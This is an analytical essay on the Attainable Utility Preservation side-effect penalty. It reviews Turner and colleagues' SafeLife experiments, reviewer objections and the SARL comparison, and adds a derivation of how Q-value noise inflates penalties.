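The agent therefore first learns the task with almost no penalty, then has to keep earning the same reward with fewer side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley had already taken a similar approach, slowly raising a simpler penalty during training.

Starting with a high λ could stop the agent from learning the task at all. A new agent acts almost at random, so it incurs penalties constantly and seldom scores. Suppose its actions differ from the no-op by 2 on average, and it fills a goal square, for a reward of 3, once every 50 steps. Its task reward is 3/50 = 0.06 per step. With λ = 0.1, it loses 0.2 per step in penalties and would do better by standing still, which never incurs a penalty. Once its policy has moved towards standing still, the agent tries fewer of the actions that would have taught it to score.

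With λ = 0.001, the same clumsy agent loses only 0.002 per step, so it still has reason to keep trying. Later it might fill a goal square every 10 steps, with an average difference of 1. Its net reward would then be positive even under the full penalty, because it gains 0.3 per step and loses 0.1.

A final value of λ can be too high even if λ is raised slowly. When Turner and colleagues tried final values up to 5, the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving as the value rose further. In the gridworlds, the limit was easy to calculate. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent lost all its auxiliary value, and the scaling term turned this loss into a penalty of exactly λ. Reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and Turner and colleagues found that no agent with λ above 1 did it. The SafeLife version has no scaling term, so the limit depends on the size of the encoder's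 rewards, and designers have to find it by experiment.

The 2019 paper also suggests starting that experiment with a high λ and lowering it from one training run to the next until the agent does something useful, so that the first useful agent is also a cautious one. This is compatible with raising λ *within* each run.

The paper's description of the hyperparameter sweep gives the starting value as 0.01 in one place and 0.001 in another. The appendix and the table of settings both give 0.001, so that value is more likely to be right.

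The paper is also inconsistent about λ for the random projection. The table of settings lists it as 0.001 with no increase, but the appendix describes the rising schedule as if it applied to both versions. If λ did stay at 0.001, any difference in results between the encoder and the random projection could come partly from the strength of the penalty.

### Why reversible actions are cheap

An agent can't do much without moving about and pushing things, so the penalty has to be small for changes it can easily undo. The bound mentioned earlier, Proposition 1 in Turner and colleagues' paper, limits these penalties. If the agent can get from state s to state s′ with certainty in k₁ steps and back in k₂, and k is the larger of the two, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1 the optimal values satisfy

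$$\big|V^*(s)-V^*(s')\big| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} \;<\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent in s can go to s′ and then act optimally. In the worst case it collects no reward on the way, so V\*(s) is at least γ^k₁ V\*(s′). V\*(s′) therefore exceeds V\*(s) by at most (1 − γ^k₁)V\*(s′). No value can be larger than 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total for a reward of 1 at every step forever, which gives the bound. The same argument in the other direction covers the case where s is worth more.

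With γ = 0.97, the bound is 2.9 for three steps and 8.8 for ten, while the ceiling is 33.3. Suppose the agent pushes a crate, and it could get from either the resulting board or the one it would have had by waiting to the other in three steps. The two boards differ in value by at most 2.9. The Q-values differ by slightly less, because the boards are one step in the future, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty for the push is at most 0.28. The penalty for an action that the agent can never undo could be up to 3.2.

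The penalty for a change that takes k steps to undo is at most 1 − γ^k of the maximum, so reversible actions are penalized relatively more when γ is low. A change that takes three steps to undo can incur up to 8.7% of the maximum penalty at γ = 0.97, but only 1.2% at 0.996, the value used in the gridworld experiments. Turner and colleagues saw this effect in 2019, when an agent with a low γ received a substantial penalty just for moving because its auxiliary values depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. In the crate world, a γ of about 0.996 worked best.

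SafeLife agents use a discount factor γ of 0.97 because they can lose task reward after earning it. Wainwright and Eckersley found that with a high γ, the gains and losses tended to cancel out, which made exploration difficult. With a low γ, agents focused so much on avoiding immediate losses that they often got stuck holding a pattern in place. Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97 as a compromise, and Turner and colleagues use it for the auxiliary reward as well. Turner and colleagues don't report whether a higher γ for the auxiliary reward alone would reduce the penalty for ordinary movement.

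Turner and colleagues write that, in theory, AUP penalizes actions in proportion to how irreversible they are. The proposition supports only part of this claim. It limits the penalty for reversible actions but doesn't guarantee a large penalty for irreversible ones, which may not affect the auxiliary goal. The submitted version also had a theorem giving a minimum penalty. A reviewer objected that the minimum had not been shown to be large, and the published version omits the theorem.

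The proposition also requires the agent to be able to return with certainty. On levels with spawners, the agent can rarely restore a board exactly, so the bound seldom applies there. More importantly, the bound applies to true optimal values. A learned network could output 12 for one board and 20 for another one step away, and the agent would be penalized for a difference of about 8 that doesn't exist in the true values.

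### The need for a no-op

AUP needs a no-op to calculate its penalty, and SafeLife and the gridworlds both provide one. A reviewer pointed out that more realistic environments might have no clear choice of no-op, and Turner and colleagues list this among the method's open problems.

Wainwright and Eckersley warn that when a self-driving car's actions are compared with inaction, the least disruptive option may be to let go of the wheel and crash. On a straight road the comparison does little harm, because the car can take the wheel again a moment later. On a fast bend, steering might keep an auxiliary value at 30 while letting go reduces it to 2. AUP penalizes the size of the difference regardless of its sign, so steering receives a penalty of 28λ and letting go receives none.

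The obvious remedy is to replace the no-op with a safer default, such as staying in lane and braking gently. The formula allows this, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes AUP as measuring distance from a "baseline" without requiring that baseline to be inaction. But someone still has to choose a default that is harmless in every situation, which requires knowing a good deal about what counts as harm.

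Even where a no-op exists, comparing an action with it over a single step can miss delayed harm, as it did in the off-switch world. The agent could still disable the switch after waiting one step, so Turner and colleagues calculate an unscaled penalty of only 1. A comparison with being shut down would have given 250.

Their solution was to compare acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, over nine steps. This requires a model that predicts what will happen while the agent waits. The SafeLife agents have no such model, so they use the one-step comparison.

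### Side effects during training

AUP is meant to produce a policy that causes little damage, but it doesn't prevent damage while the agent is learning that policy. There is no penalty in the first 1.1 million steps. The agent acts at random for 100,000 of them, and for the other million the auxiliary agent pursues the encoder reward even if that means destroying green patterns. When the second agent starts, λ is a hundredth of its final value, and λ only reaches half its final value at about step three million.

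One reviewer thought the paper should better justify a penalty that doesn't prevent mistakes during learning. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that their agent can still make serious mistakes in training. They expect AUP to be compatible with methods for preventing such mistakes, but report no experiment that combines them.

Damage during training doesn't matter in a game, since every episode starts with a fresh level. For a physical robot, the designers could train in a simulator and install only the finished policy. The robot would break no real vases while learning, but its policy would no longer receive penalties, so its caution in a real house would depend on how well its habits from the simulator carried over.

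## What the SafeLife experiments found

On all four SafeLife tasks, AUP agents caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty, with reductions ranging from about a quarter to nearly three quarters. On three of the tasks, the AUP agents also earned about as much reward or more. However, Turner and colleagues measured these results on the same levels the agents had trained on, and a further experiment with the same settings gave a smaller reduction in side effects.

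### How the comparison worked

For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four *curricula*, each a set of eight random levels. An agent trains on one curriculum and plays its levels in random order. The comparison covers five kinds of training:

- PPO on the task reward alone, which is the baseline.
- DQN (deep Q-network) on the task reward alone. In this older algorithm, a neural network estimates the value of each action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate.
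- AUP with its default settings: one auxiliary reward, an encoder that outputs one number, and a final λ of 0.1.
- AUP with a random projection in place of the encoder.
- PPO on the task reward minus a *state-change penalty*, which grows as the board becomes less like the starting board.

On each task, every kind of agent except DQN had 18 runs with different random seeds, five on each of three curricula and three on the fourth. DQN skipped the fourth curriculum, so it had 15 runs.

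Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on append-still-easy and then applied them unchanged to the other three tasks, so the results on those three are a fairer test of the method.

An AUP agent trains on the task for 3.9 million steps. Episodes last at most 1,001 steps, so it plays at least 3,896 episodes, or more than 480 on each of its eight levels, and could have memorised where the green patterns were. Memorisation alone wouldn't have made it avoid them, because only the penalty discouraged disturbing them. But these results don't show whether the agent would also avoid them on a new level.

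### Results on the four tasks

| Task | AUP: side effects compared with PPO | AUP: reward compared with PPO | State-change penalty | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP | More side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | About the same as PPO on both |
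| Append-still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | Slightly worse than AUP on both |
| Append-spawn | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all | Same reward as AUP, 52% of PPO's side effects |

On append-still-easy, the AUP agent overtook PPO despite starting on the task 1.1 million steps late. PPO's reward levelled off at about two million steps. AUP had matched it by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps on the task, and was ahead by step 2.8 million. DQN learned more slowly but eventually earned more than AUP.

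Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might act as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that helps an agent learn its task. This would be surprising, because designers usually need to know the task to write such a signal, and the encoder's reward has nothing to do with goal squares. They didn't test the idea. They use the result to answer Wainwright and Eckersley's speculation that avoiding side effects must reduce an agent's task reward. They reply that this may be true of optimal policies, but learned policies are rarely optimal, so even with a penalty there can be room to earn more reward and cause fewer side effects.

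Append-still fits Wainwright and Eckersley's view better. With more green cells on the board, AUP earned less reward than both PPO and DQN. Its episodes averaged about 780 steps, against 472 for PPO. Turner and colleagues published two randomly chosen recordings of each agent on this task. In one of the two levels, both the AUP and PPO agents earn some reward and then stall. AUP doesn't penalize standing still, which may make stalling more attractive.

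The state-change penalty did well on side effects in all three tasks without spawners. Little changes on these boards unless the agent changes it, so penalizing any change comes close to penalizing the side-effect score itself. But the penalty applies to filling a goal square just as it does to damaging a green pattern, and agents trained with it consistently received less reward than AUP agents. AUP also gave only a small penalty for pushing a crate that the agent could push back, while the state-change penalty applied for as long as the crate was out of place.

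On append-spawn, the state-change penalty failed because the spawners keep producing yellow cells, so the board drifts away from its starting state whatever the agent does. The agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. According to a SafeLife guide from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, such an agent may even destroy the spawners to stop the board from changing, in which case the penalty itself causes side effects. AUP avoids most of this problem because it compares acting with waiting for one step, and the spawners are active in both cases. Its agents beat PPO on reward and side effects, and finished in 67% of the time.

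Oddly, AUP did much better here than on prune-still-easy, which looks like an easier task. Turner and colleagues list this as an open question. Tuning the settings on an append task may have contributed, although those settings didn't transfer especially well to append-still either.

The published paper reports both that the random projection did "extremely poorly" on append-spawn and that it matched AUP's reward there while removing 48% of PPO's side effects. The second claim is more likely to be right, since the paper's discussion also says that the projection worked well on this task. The first may be left over from the version submitted for review, in which the projection failed to learn append-spawn at all. If the 48% figure is right, a learned encoder isn't always necessary, though the projection reduced side effects only slightly on the other three tasks. The comparison may also be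 uneven, because the projection's λ may have stayed at 0.001.

The submitted version reported three trials per task and mostly larger differences between AUP and PPO. On append-still-easy, AUP had less than a twentieth of PPO's side effects. On append-still, AUP's episodes were half as long as PPO's, whereas in the published results they are 1.65 times as long. On append-spawn, AUP's reward was 131% of PPO's and its side effects were 46%. Other details may have changed between the versions, but the published averages are more reliable because they come from six times as many runs. The size of the change in results suggests that three runs are too few for reliable measurements in SafeLife.

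### Varying the settings

Turner and colleagues also ran a sweep on append-still-easy, varying the number of training levels, the latent dimension Z, the number of auxiliary rewards and the final λ. For each setting they averaged the last 100 episodes over five runs on each of three curricula. The table gives the side-effect score, with the reward in brackets.

| Training levels | PPO | AUP, Z = 1 | AUP, Z = 4 | AUP, Z = 16 | AUP, Z = 64 |
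|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 (31.4) | 2.19 (30.9) | 2.52 (32.1) | 2.91 (35.4) | 2.49 (25.6) |
| 16 | 4.45 (31.6) | 2.89 (25.3) | 3.41 (30.7) | 4.25 (28.1) | 3.95 (27.9) |
| 32 | 4.12 (33.5) | 3.01 (25.5) | 3.39 (27.7) | 3.93 (29.3) | 4.05 (26.9) |
| A new level every episode | 5.04 (32.1) | 3.93 (26.1) | 4.22 (30.7) | 3.95 (32.0) | 4.16 (29.5) |

Every AUP score is lower than the PPO score in the same row, though the difference is sometimes small. With 32 levels and Z = 64, the AUP score is less than 2% lower.

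An encoder with a single output (Z = 1) gave the fewest side effects in every row. A larger Z makes the penalty heavier at the same λ, which should have reduced side effects if the penalty were accurate. Turner and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the higher-dimensional rewards poorly. However, Z = 4 earned more reward than Z = 1 in every row, and with eight levels Z = 16 earned more than PPO while causing about two thirds as many side effects as PPO. A designer who cared more about the task might reasonably choose one of those settings.

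The bottom row is the closest Turner and colleagues came to testing AUP on unfamiliar levels. Each episode takes place on a new level, so the last 100 episodes are all on levels the agent hasn't played before. In those episodes, AUP had 16% to 22% fewer side effects than PPO, compared with 48% fewer in the default setting, which uses eight familiar levels. At Z = 1, AUP also earned 19% less reward than PPO. At Z = 16, it earned almost exactly the same reward as PPO, with 22% fewer side effects. AUP therefore still reduces side effects on new levels, but by much less than in the headline results.

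The submitted version attributed the decline to PPO generalizing poorly to new levels. A reviewer doubted this because PPO without the penalty hadn't become much worse, and the published figures support the reviewer. With a new level every episode instead of eight levels, PPO's reward is slightly higher, at 32.1 compared with 31.4, and its side effects are 19% higher. AUP's side effects at Z = 1 are 79% higher. The published paper drops the PPO explanation and points to the limits of a one-number code instead.

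The next table starts from the default setting and changes one thing at a time.

| Change from the default | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 auxiliary rewards | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 auxiliary rewards | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 auxiliary rewards | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| Final λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| Final λ = 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| Final λ = 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Four auxiliary rewards were worse than one on both measures. Eight gave a low side-effect score, but only because the agent did almost nothing useful. These results surprised Turner and colleagues, because extra auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting task performance.

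The training schedule might explain it. If every run still had five million steps, including a million for each auxiliary reward, an agent with two auxiliary rewards would have had 2.9 million left for the task, one with four would have had 0.9 million, and one with eight would have had none. The rewards in the table fall in much the same way. Turner and colleagues don't say how they divided the steps, so this is only a guess, but if it is right, the sweep is weak evidence about whether several goals are better than one. The goals may also have been similar to each other, since the sweep kept Z at 1, where one encoder supplies only one goal.

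Raising λ reduced side effects mainly by reducing activity. At λ = 0.5, the agent had 45% of the side effects and 39% of the reward it had at the default λ. At 1, it had 16% of the side effects and 10% of the reward. The heavier penalties thus led to slightly more side effects per unit of reward, though still fewer than PPO. At 5, the agent no longer moved. The published sweep has no final value below 0.1, so a smaller penalty might have worked better.

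### Two figures for the same setting

The default setting produced different results on the same task in the two experiments. In the comparison of training methods, it caused 27.8% of PPO's side effects and earned a higher reward than PPO. In the sweep, it caused 52% of PPO's side effects (2.19 against 4.25) and earned 98% of its reward.

The 27.8% comes from smoothed learning curves at five million steps, covering four curricula and 18 runs. The sweep instead averages the last 100 episodes of each run, and it covers three curricula and 15 runs.

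The extra curriculum probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the other three curricula were the same in both experiments and AUP caused no side effects on the fourth, PPO would have needed an average score of about 18 on the fourth to bring the overall figure down to 27.8%. That is more than four times its average on the other three. Smoothing, or differences between separate sets of runs, would have to account for the rest.

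A reviewer noticed a similar mismatch in the submitted version, where the sweep gave the default setting a side-effect score of about zero but the learning curve was higher. Turner and colleagues replied that the sweep had recorded only the last episode, while the curve was a rolling average, and promised to fix it. The published sweep uses 100 episodes, but its score is now higher than the curve's. "About half" is the safer summary of what AUP achieved on this task, because the sweep's averaging is clearer and its figure is less favorable to AUP.

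### Longer training and different levels

Another reviewer asked what would happen if training continued past five million steps. An agent might learn to satisfy its one auxiliary goal in ways that no longer protected the green cells, and so start causing more damage. Turner and colleagues extended three runs per task to 15 million steps and reported how AUP's side-effect score changed:

| Task | Change in side-effect score |
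|---|---|
| Append-still | −53% |
| Append-still-easy | −24% |
| Prune-still-easy | −12% |
| Append-spawn | +17% |

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* concludes that AUP does not overfit with more training. Results on three of the tasks support this. Side effects increased on append-spawn, although with three runs this could be chance. The paper doesn't report rewards for these runs, so the agents might have become safer partly by doing less. The PPO runs weren't extended for comparison, so it's unclear whether AUP's advantage grew or PPO would have improved as well.

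Results also varied a lot between curricula. Turner and colleagues plotted each one separately and concluded that AUP's performance is sensitive to which levels the generator produces. They also left open how often an unlucky set of levels makes AUP do relatively worse, and four curricula per task are too few to answer that question.

### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer pointed out that several of the main results overlapped heavily. The shaded bands around the learning curves show one standard deviation in each direction, and those for AUP and PPO often covered the same range. The published paper includes more runs but still reports no statistical test.

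The averages can be distinguishable even when the bands overlap. The standard error of an average over 18 independent runs is about a quarter of the standard deviation, so a fairly small difference between averages could still be real. But runs on the same curriculum are not independent, because they share the same eight levels. If most of the variation comes from the levels, there are effectively only four samples, and the standard error is about half the standard deviation. Even then, the 61% reduction on append-spawn is large enough to take seriously, but the one-quarter reduction on prune-still-easy is less certain.

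The same reviewer asked what a lower side-effect score means in practice. Turner and colleagues answered that halving the score means disturbing about half as many green cells. By their rule of thumb of about 4 points per pattern, the PPO agent in the sweep disturbed roughly one pattern per episode, and the default AUP agent disturbed one every two episodes. The reviewer also asked how this would carry over to more realistic environments. That can't be determined from a count of green patterns, because a household robot that broke one vase a day instead of two would still do too much damage to be very useful.

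Other reviewers wanted more comparisons. Turner and colleagues added DQN, but only without a penalty, so they tested AUP with just one learning algorithm. They declined to add relative reachability or the random rewards of the 2019 version because neither was workable at SafeLife's scale.

A reviewer also suggested constrained methods, which maximize reward while keeping a specified cost below a limit, but the published paper doesn't include them. The comparison would have been awkward because constrained methods need someone to define the cost, and AUP doesn't. It could still have been useful for showing how few side effects an agent can cause on these levels when it is told exactly what to avoid.

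The reviewer who asked most of the experimental questions called the work ground-breaking but thought it was only a proof of concept that AUP can scale, not a thorough evaluation of AUP and its competitors, and that assessment still seems about right.

### SARL: unseen levels, but more information

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) tested agents on SafeLife levels they had never played. Its method also gives the agents much more help by using SafeLife's own side-effect signal during training.

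SARL trains two agents. A *safe agent* ignores the task and learns only to minimize side effects, with SafeLife's step-by-step measure of them as its reward signal. A *task agent* learns the task with PPO, and its training also minimizes the difference between the two agents' choices:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \beta\, D(\pi_{\text{task}}, \pi_{\text{safe}})$$

Here π_task and π_safe are the probabilities that the two agents give to each action, D is a distance between these two sets of probabilities, and β sets the distance's weight. Suppose the task agent would destroy a nearby green cell with probability 0.6 and the safe agent with probability 0.02. The distance is large, so training pushes the task agent towards the safe agent's choices. The Jensen–Shannon distance, one of those Miret and colleagues used, is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most about 0.69.

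This design lets one safe agent serve several tasks. Miret and colleagues trained a safe agent on a prune or append task without spawners and then reused it, with no further training, on other tasks, including levels where the patterns keep changing. The results were about as good as with a new safe agent. AUP's auxiliary network might be reusable in the same way, since its reward doesn't depend on the task either, but Turner and colleagues trained a new one for each task.

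Every 100,000 steps, Miret and colleagues tested the task agent on 100 levels that were not in its training set, which is a harder test than AUP's. However, they reported the version of each agent that had done best so far on those same levels, judged by episode length. Using the test levels to choose the agent probably makes the scores somewhat too high.

SARL mostly matched a simpler method that subtracts the side-effect signal directly from the reward. It did better on prune levels with changing patterns, where the simpler method caused few side effects but didn't succeed at the task. Miret and colleagues included neither AUP nor an agent with no penalty, so their results can't be compared with AUP's percentages.

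The more basic difference is that SARL's safe agent learns from a step-by-step side-effect signal, while AUP receives neither that signal nor the end-of-episode side-effect score used in the final test. SARL therefore comes close to breaking SafeLife's rule against training on the side-effect score. A robot in a house would have no such signal unless somebody had already worked out what counts as damage.

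### Later tests

There appears to be no published replication of the AUP results in SafeLife, and no test of AUP with learned auxiliary Q-functions in any other high-dimensional environment, so the evidence still comes from one team's experiments in one game. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the SafeLife study.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) reports another test of AUP, this time in small gridworlds. The agent acts for a while before learning its true objective, and is scored on how well it then achieves that objective. Across 1,000 random objectives, AUP agents tended to score higher than ordinary ones, though not always. When the true objective was to reach the goal without causing the side effect, AUP scored 472 points higher in one gridworld and 495 higher in another. When the objective was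 reversed, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. An agent that has avoided the side effect can still cause it later. These results support the reasoning behind AUP, but not the use of neural networks to estimate its penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a more recent paper, keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-functions with scores from other sources, such as smaller language models, so it does not test the learned Q-networks.

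## How an error in a Q-value becomes an error in the penalty

AUP penalizes an action using the absolute difference between its auxiliary Q-value and the Q-value of doing nothing. Any error that the two values share cancels in the subtraction. Taking the absolute value turns the remaining error into an extra penalty, which is largest, on average, for harmless actions and is always zero for doing nothing.

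Turner and colleagues' 2019 convergence proof bounds the worst possible error in the penalty, but neither of their papers estimates the typical error. The derivation below is original. It needs only basic probability and a few assumptions about the errors, some of which are probably too pessimistic.

### Which errors cancel

Write each learned Q-value as the true optimal value plus an error e:

$$Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) + e(s,a)$$

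Let D be the true difference between the action and the no-op, Q\*(s,a) − Q\*(s,∅). The difference that goes into the penalty is then

$$\big|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)\big| = \big|D + e(s,a) - e(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

In the earlier example, doing nothing was worth 12.0 and destroying a green cell was worth 5.0. If the network overestimates both by 3, it outputs 15.0 and 8.0, and the difference is still 7.0. If it overestimates only the value of doing nothing by 3, the difference becomes 10.0, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty rises from 0.7 to 1.0. A network can therefore have a large error in its estimate of how good a board is for the auxiliary goal and still produce the right penalty, as long as the error is the same for every action on that board.

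This cancellation is exact only in the 2020 version of AUP. The 2019 version also divides by the auxiliary value of doing nothing, so a shared error changes the divisor. With the same numbers and one auxiliary goal, the scaled penalty (before multiplying by λ) falls from 7/12 = 0.58 to 7/15 = 0.47.

Scale errors don't cancel in the 2020 version. If every Q-value is 20% too large, every penalty is also 20% too large, though designers can correct this by lowering λ.

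By the same formula, if every Q-value is within δ of its true value, the errors in the two Q-values can differ by at most 2δ, so the penalty is wrong by at most 2λδ. In a table, δ shrinks towards zero as training continues, but in a frozen network it stays fixed.

### Small differences between large values

The effect of an error in the penalty depends on its size relative to the differences between actions, which can be far smaller than the Q-values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from the video game Seaquest. After training, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. An error of 1% of that value would be 0.15, nearly four times the gap.

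AUP's differences are probably larger than this, because it compares actions with the no-op and some actions do lasting damage. But most actions in SafeLife are ordinary moves. With γ = 0.97, a Q-value sums reward over roughly the next 33 steps, and one ordinary move has little effect on most of them. A network can therefore predict auxiliary values accurately by normal standards and still get the differences between actions wrong.

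### How noise becomes a false penalty

Suppose an action has no effect on the auxiliary goal, so D = 0 and the correct penalty is zero. Suppose also that each of the two Q-values is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently of the other. The difference between the errors is then 0 half the time, +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time, so it averages zero. But AUP takes the absolute value, which is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average becomes 0.5. This is a *false penalty*, and no negative errors offset it because a penalty can't be negative.

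Normally distributed errors give a similar result. If each error has mean zero and standard deviation s, and the two are independent, their difference is normal with standard deviation s√2. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average difference before multiplying by λ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|e(s,a)-e(s,\varnothing)\big| = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\cdot s\sqrt{2} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

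With s = 0.5, the average is 0.56, and at λ = 0.1 the agent loses about 0.056 per step. If it acts at every step of a long episode, the discounted total is 0.056/(1 − 0.97), or about 1.9. Filling a goal square earns 3 points, so the false penalties cancel more than half the reward for filling one, even though the agent has done no damage.

The value s = 0.5 is only an illustration, since Turner and colleagues don't report how accurate their auxiliary network was. It isn't an especially large error, because it is 1.5% of 33.3, the maximum Q-value when auxiliary rewards are between 0 and 1.

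Independence is the more doubtful assumption. One network produces both values from the same board, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. With correlation ρ, the average false penalty becomes 2s√((1 − ρ)/π), which is zero only if the errors are identical. At ρ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the average is 0.18 instead of 0.56, and the discounted total falls from 1.9 to 0.6.

These averages are over many boards. On any one board, the frozen network gives the same action the same false penalty every time, so repeated visits don't average the error away. The agent can learn which harmless actions have small errors and choose those. This makes its total false penalty smaller than calculated, but it can also lead the agent to take a roundabout route for reasons unrelated to side effects.

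### Why noise favours doing nothing

When the agent does nothing, AUP subtracts Q(s,∅) from itself, so the penalty is exactly zero however wrong that Q-value is. Turner and colleagues wanted inaction to carry no penalty and gave this as one reason for comparing each action with the no-op at the same step. This causes no problem when the Q-values are accurate, because harmless actions also go unpenalized, but when they are noisy, nearly every action is penalized except doing nothing.

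This changes which tasks are worth doing. Suppose the agent's only opportunity is a goal square worth 3 points, which it can fill on its nth step. It pays an average false penalty on each of those n steps, and then stops. Acting beats standing still if

$$3\gamma^{\,n-1} > \lambda\,\frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

With accurate Q-values, the right-hand side is zero, and the agent should go to the goal square no matter how far away it is. With s = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it should go only if it can fill the square within 31 steps. Raising s to 1 lowers this limit to 19 steps, and raising λ to 0.5 instead lowers it to 9. Noise may therefore have helped make the SafeLife agents inactive at high values of λ, although an accurate penalty would also discourage movement if λ were high enough.

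Penalizing only losses of auxiliary value would halve the false penalty, because AUP would then ignore the half of the errors that look like gains. But it would not remove the bias towards inaction, and AUP would no longer protect against agents that disable their off-switches.

### Large effects and small ones

When an action does have a true effect, noise can make the difference look larger or smaller, and these errors partly offset each other. The size of a normal variable whose mean isn't zero follows a *folded normal distribution*. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give its mean as

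$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\, e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2} + D\,\big[1-2\Phi(-D/\sigma)\big]$$

in the case where D is positive. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, which is s√2 in this case, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At D = 0 the formula gives the false penalty calculated above. The table shows its results for s = 0.5, before multiplying by λ.

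| True difference D | Average difference with noise | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.00 | Less than 0.01 |
| 7 | 7.00 | Less than 0.01 |

When the true difference is large, noise almost never changes its sign, so taking the absolute value has almost no effect and the positive and negative errors average out. According to Tsagris and colleagues, the folded normal distribution is close to the ordinary normal once the mean exceeds about three standard deviations, which here is a true difference of 2.1.

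Noise therefore raises the penalty for harmless actions but not for very harmful ones, which narrows the contrast between them. In the earlier example, destroying the green cell had a difference of 7.0 and stepping away had a difference of 0.4, a ratio of 17.5 to 1. Noise lowers the ratio to about 11 to 1, so the agent still has a strong reason to spare the cell. The contrast shrinks much more for slight damage. An action with a true difference of 0.4 should be penalized 0.4 more than a harmless one, but with noise the gap is only 0.09 on average.

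Individual comparisons are less reliable than the averages. If the errors for two actions and the no-op are independent with s = 0.5, an action with a true difference of 1 gets a smaller penalty than a harmless action about one time in four. This happens about one time in twenty for a true difference of 2, and almost never for a true difference of 7.

Raising λ multiplies false and true penalties alike, so it doesn't restore the contrast between them. Designers who find that noise has made an agent too passive will probably lower λ, which also lowers the penalty for real damage.

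### Averaging over several networks

Using more auxiliary rewards doesn't solve the problem, because AUP takes the absolute value of the Q-value difference for each auxiliary reward before averaging. The terms for a harmless action are therefore all zero or positive and can't cancel.

Averaging over auxiliary rewards does reduce the variation in the false penalty. With s = 0.5 and one auxiliary reward, the difference for a harmless action averages 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.43. With 30 auxiliary rewards and independent errors, it still averages 0.56, but the standard deviation is only 0.08. Most harmless actions then get about the same false penalty, so errors have less influence on which one the agent chooses. An action that does slight damage is also less likely to get a smaller penalty than a harmless one. However, the false penalty still applies to every action except doing nothing.

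Averaging works much better if the designers train several networks on the *same* auxiliary reward and average their outputs before dropping the sign. Suppose four such networks estimate the difference for a harmless action as 0.8, −0.5, −0.6 and 0.4. The result is 0.03 if the designers average before dropping the sign, compared with 0.58 if they drop the signs first.

With K networks whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the averaged error is s/√K, and the false penalty shrinks by the same factor:

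| Number of networks or rewards | Different rewards, averaged after dropping the sign | Same reward, averaged before dropping the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Averaging across networks only reduces errors that differ between them. If the networks train on similar experience and all make the same mistake about a rare board, the mistake remains in the average. Using several networks also multiplies the amount of training. Averaging the changes in *different* auxiliary values before taking absolute values would require less training, but opposite changes would cancel. An action that raised one auxiliary value by 5 and lowered another by 5 would appear to have no effect.

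### Networks that miss real damage

The errors so far have been unrelated to the action's true effect, but errors can also cancel that effect and make the penalty too small. Suppose the true values are again 12.0 for doing nothing and 5.0 for destroying the green cell, but the network outputs 12.0 and 11.9. The error of +6.9 for destroying the cell removes almost all of the difference between the two values, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.01 instead of 0.7.

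A network like this can look very accurate during training. Suppose the true Q-values vary between boards with a standard deviation of 5, and between actions on the same board with a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that gives every action the average value for its board has a mean squared error of 0.25, while the total variance is 25.25. It explains 99% of the variation in Q-values but never produces a penalty, because it values every action the same as the no-op. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works. A better test would measure the error in the difference from the no-op, on boards where someone has calculated or simulated the true difference.

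If a network consistently outputs a tenth of each true difference, multiplying λ by ten will correct the penalty. In practice the network's outputs will contain some noise, which the higher λ also multiplies. With s = 0.5, the false penalty would rise from 0.056 to 0.56 per step. AUP is limited by how strongly the network responds to real effects relative to its noise, and changing λ cannot improve this ratio because it scales both equally.

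During training, a false penalty discourages the agent from taking a harmless action, while a missed penalty leaves a harmful shortcut with a higher return than the safe route, so PPO makes the agent more likely to take the shortcut. Even if the network misses damage on only a few kinds of board, the trained agent may cause much of its damage on those boards.

### Learning the difference directly

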